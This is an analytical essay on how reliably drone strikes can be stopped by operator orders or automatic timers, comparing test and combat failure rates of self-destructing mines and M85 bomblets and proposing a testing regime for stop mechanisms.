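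Drones of all kinds now carry out most attacks. CSIS put their share of strike missions at roughly 80 percent in mid-2026. In September, Ukraine's former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov put their share of battlefield strikes at more than 95 percent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Neither figure shows how many of these drones could finish an attack on their own.

Some units have kept the link to the pilot by using fiber-optic drones, which trail a cable and so have no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these make up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. A cable should let the pilot keep watching and change course until the last moment. But the National Guard is not typical. The Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine relied on cables far less than Russia did, and that the price of a 50-kilometer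 spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500. A complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350.

A link can also fail because the company that provides it decides to cut it off. On February 1, 2026, SpaceX blocked its Starlink satellite service for Russian users in Ukraine. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* found that this was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges. Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026) reported that Starlink disruptions in October put Ukraine's recent gains against Russian drones at risk. Losing a satellite service can prevent many operators from sending stop orders at the same time.

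This is good evidence that links fail often and that armies now build drones to attack even when they do, but it does not show how well stop orders work when the link holds. Neither army appears to have published how many stop orders its pilots send, how many reach the drones, or how many drones then abort.

### Mines that should have destroyed themselves

Automatic stops have a longer public record. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, examined the self-destructing mines that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. Soldiers or aircrews could set most types to last 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The designers made the mines self-destruct early rather than late, so a 4-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. A mine that fails an electronic check when it arms destroys itself immediately. As a backup, the battery should run down within 120 days.

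The Pentagon told GAO that self-destruction worked 99.99 percent of the time, citing tests of nearly 67,000 mines over 14 years. According to an Army field manual, however, 2 to 5 percent of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. The services reported using about 118,000 of these mines in the war. At the Pentagon's rate, about 12 would have failed, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977.

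In its reply, the Department of Defense called the contractor's data unreliable. The contractor had counted 746 failed RAAM anti-tank mines, although US forces had fired only 432. This is a serious objection, but even without the RAAM mines, 1,231 of about 117,200 mines failed, or roughly 1 percent, which is still a hundred times the Pentagon's rate.

Incomplete records of how many mines the services used cannot explain the gap either. At a failure rate of 0.01 percent, US forces would have had to use more than 12 million mines to produce 1,231 failures, but they took only 2.2 million to the region. For that rate to be correct, the contractor must have misidentified most of what it found. That is possible, but the Pentagon's own program manager visited the site and considered the contractor's recording thorough and accurate.

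The count still does not show how many mines remained active, because a mine that failed to explode may have had a dead battery, in which case the backup had worked. The clearance teams treated the mines as dangerous, and some members believed they had heard Gators explode more than a year after the war.

### Bomblets that failed more often in war

The M85, an Israeli-designed cluster bomblet, allows a cleaner comparison between tests and combat. It should explode on impact, and a self-destruct device should set it off if the main fuze fails. Many governments considered it the most reliable bomblet of its kind. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) compared Norwegian tests with what clearance teams found in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war.

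| | Bomblets that failed to explode |
| --- | --- |
| British planning figure for Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Three sites in Lebanon, 2006 war | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

The Lebanese figures may not be typical, because the researchers could study only places where somebody had reported unexploded bomblets, so any strike that left none would have been missing from their sample. But they also excluded shells that had failed to open properly, which left many more bomblets behind. Conditions were also favorable, with fairly hard ground, good weather and professional gun crews.

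The tests also provided little evidence of how reliably the self-destruct device works. Norway fired 9,408 bomblets, but they landed on hard gravel, where the main fuze usually worked, so the self-destruct device was needed in only 35 cases. It failed in 9 of them, or 26 percent, but with so few cases the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in eight to more than two in five. The low overall dud rate was almost entirely due to the main fuze. Without any self-destruct devices, the test would have produced 26 more duds and a dud rate of 1.38 percent.

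Trusting a device can also change how people use a weapon. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's finding that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the M85 less carefully. A commander who trusts a drone's timer might similarly send the drone closer to a town.

The M85 evidence is old, but the *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) from Norwegian People's Aid argues that no newer cluster munition changes the main findings. The organization clears unexploded bomblets and opposes their use, so it is not neutral, but it published the study with Norway's defense research institute.

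### Why a software timer may fail differently

These failure rates do not apply directly to a drone with a software timer. Firing an M85 from a gun spins it violently, which can damage its parts. A drone's takeoff is much gentler. The drone's timer is also much easier to test, since engineers can run the same software thousands of times on a bench and record every step.

These failures also differ in kind. Of Norway's 104 duds, 95 had never fully armed, so the self-destruct device could not have worked. In a US test of another mine system, Volcano, 66 of 564 mines failed. According to GAO, the failures included 24 mines that had not armed, 6 that exploded early, one that exploded late and one dud that could still explode. Only the late explosion and the dud that could still explode are comparable to a drone that keeps searching for targets after 14:20.

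A drone also has more to do than a mine when its time runs out. It may have to break off a dive, disarm its warhead and fly to a safe place, and any of these steps can go wrong. If its timer fails, it can search for another target, while a failed bomblet lies where it fell until someone disturbs it.

The most important difference between mechanical and software faults is that every copy of a program has the same mistakes. A bent part may affect only one bomblet, but a thousand drones running the same faulty timer will all fail in the same circumstances.

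### Ten active weapons or a thousand

If 1,000 weapons reach their time limit and each automatic stop has a 1 percent chance of failing, ten weapons will remain active on average. If the failures are independent, meaning one failure does not make another more likely, the number will usually be between 4 and 16. It will exceed 20 in fewer than one in 500 such operations.

Now suppose the weapons share a software fault that prevents them from stopping in one unusual situation, which has a 1 percent chance of arising during the operation. Every weapon will probably stop, but there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will remain active.

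| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number still active | 10 | 10 |
| Usual result | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Worst result in 100 operations, roughly | 18 or more | 1,000 |

In both cases, 1 percent of automatic stops fail. A commander can prepare for ten active drones, for instance by keeping troops and aircraft out of the area a little longer, but few commanders could deal with a thousand. The shared fault is also harder to find, because 99 successful operations in a row would look like proof that the timer works.

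A backup stop helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. Two independent stops that each fail 1 percent of the time will both fail once in 10,000 cases, leaving an average of 0.1 active weapons out of 1,000. If both fail together because they read the same faulty clock, the average is still ten. King and colleagues found a mechanical version of this problem in some M85 bomblets, where damage before arming had disabled both the main fuze and the self-destruct device. A battery-limited warhead would back up a software timer better than a second stop that reads the same clock.

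In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile because a tiny timing error in its software had built up over about 100 hours of continuous operation. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Other batteries ran the same software, so any of them could have developed the same error if left on long enough. Weapons can also share a hardware weakness. According to the Pentagon, all US mines since 1970 have used the same self-destruct and self-deactivation design, and GAO warned that they might therefore fail in similar ways.

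### What a convincing test would contain

The directive still requires realistic weapons testing under an urgent-need waiver, but it does not specify which failures testers must create. A convincing test of whether a drone can stop would include at least four such failures.

| Condition | What testers would vary | What they would report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost link | When the link fails, and whether it comes back | How many drones stop on time, and where they end up |
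| Wrong clock | Whether the clock runs fast, runs slow or restarts | How long each drone stays active past its limit |
| Late order | How many seconds remain before impact | The share of orders that work at each interval |
| Changed circumstances | Whether the target moves, or civilians or friendly troops arrive | Wrong attacks stopped, and right attacks stopped by mistake |

Testers should report each result separately because an average can hide the most important one. In the Norwegian tests, 0.92 percent of M85 bomblets failed when gunners used the smaller propellant charge and 1.47 percent failed with the larger one. Norway's limit was 1 percent, so the M85 would have passed if the army had tested only the smaller charge.

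The problem with averages is even clearer for late stop orders. A hypothetical drone might obey 99 percent of stop orders sent 20 seconds before impact, 90 percent at 10 seconds, 40 percent at 5 and none at 2. The average of 57 percent would hide the effect of timing. With the separate figures, an operator would know to send the order at least ten seconds before impact, and a commander would know not to count on later orders.

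King and colleagues explain that testers need 299 trials without a failure to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that a stop fails less than 1 percent of the time. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 299 successes in 299 trials would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 percent. If one trial fails, testers need 473 in total. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need 2,995 trials without a failure. Only trials in which the weapon would have continued without the stop should count toward these totals.

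Repeating the same software trial 299 times proves very little, since the program will probably do the same thing each time. The trials have to vary in the ways that real missions do, including in weather and terrain. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993) mentions rockets with a 23 percent dud rate in a test that cooled them to −25°F, and the Army had not retested them at temperatures like those in the Gulf. ARI gives the example of software trained on aerial images of Houston, which would not perform well over Russia or Germany. Similarly, a drone that reliably breaks off when it sees a bus in Texas may not recognize one in Ukraine.

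Some trials should combine failures, because failures often occur together in the field. For example, jamming might cut the link just after a dip in power restarts the clock. Testers would also need to repeat the relevant trials after each software update, since an update can introduce a fault into every drone at once.

The test should include situations in which a stop command is certain to fail, such as a ceasefire that begins while the drone is out of contact. Omitting them would make the drone look safer than it is and hide from commanders a risk that they can reduce only by setting a shorter time limit before launch.

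Cost is a weaker excuse for limited testing of cheap drones than of expensive munitions. Running 299 trials for each of the four conditions would take 1,196 flights. According to CSIS, a basic FPV drone costs about $350, and one Ukrainian company's guidance module costs $50 to $100. Even if every flight destroyed a drone, the hardware would cost about $540,000. With dummy warheads, many drones would survive, and engineers could run most of the clock trials on a bench. For a munition that costs tens of thousands of dollars, testers would have to rely more on simulation and use fewer live flights to check its accuracy.
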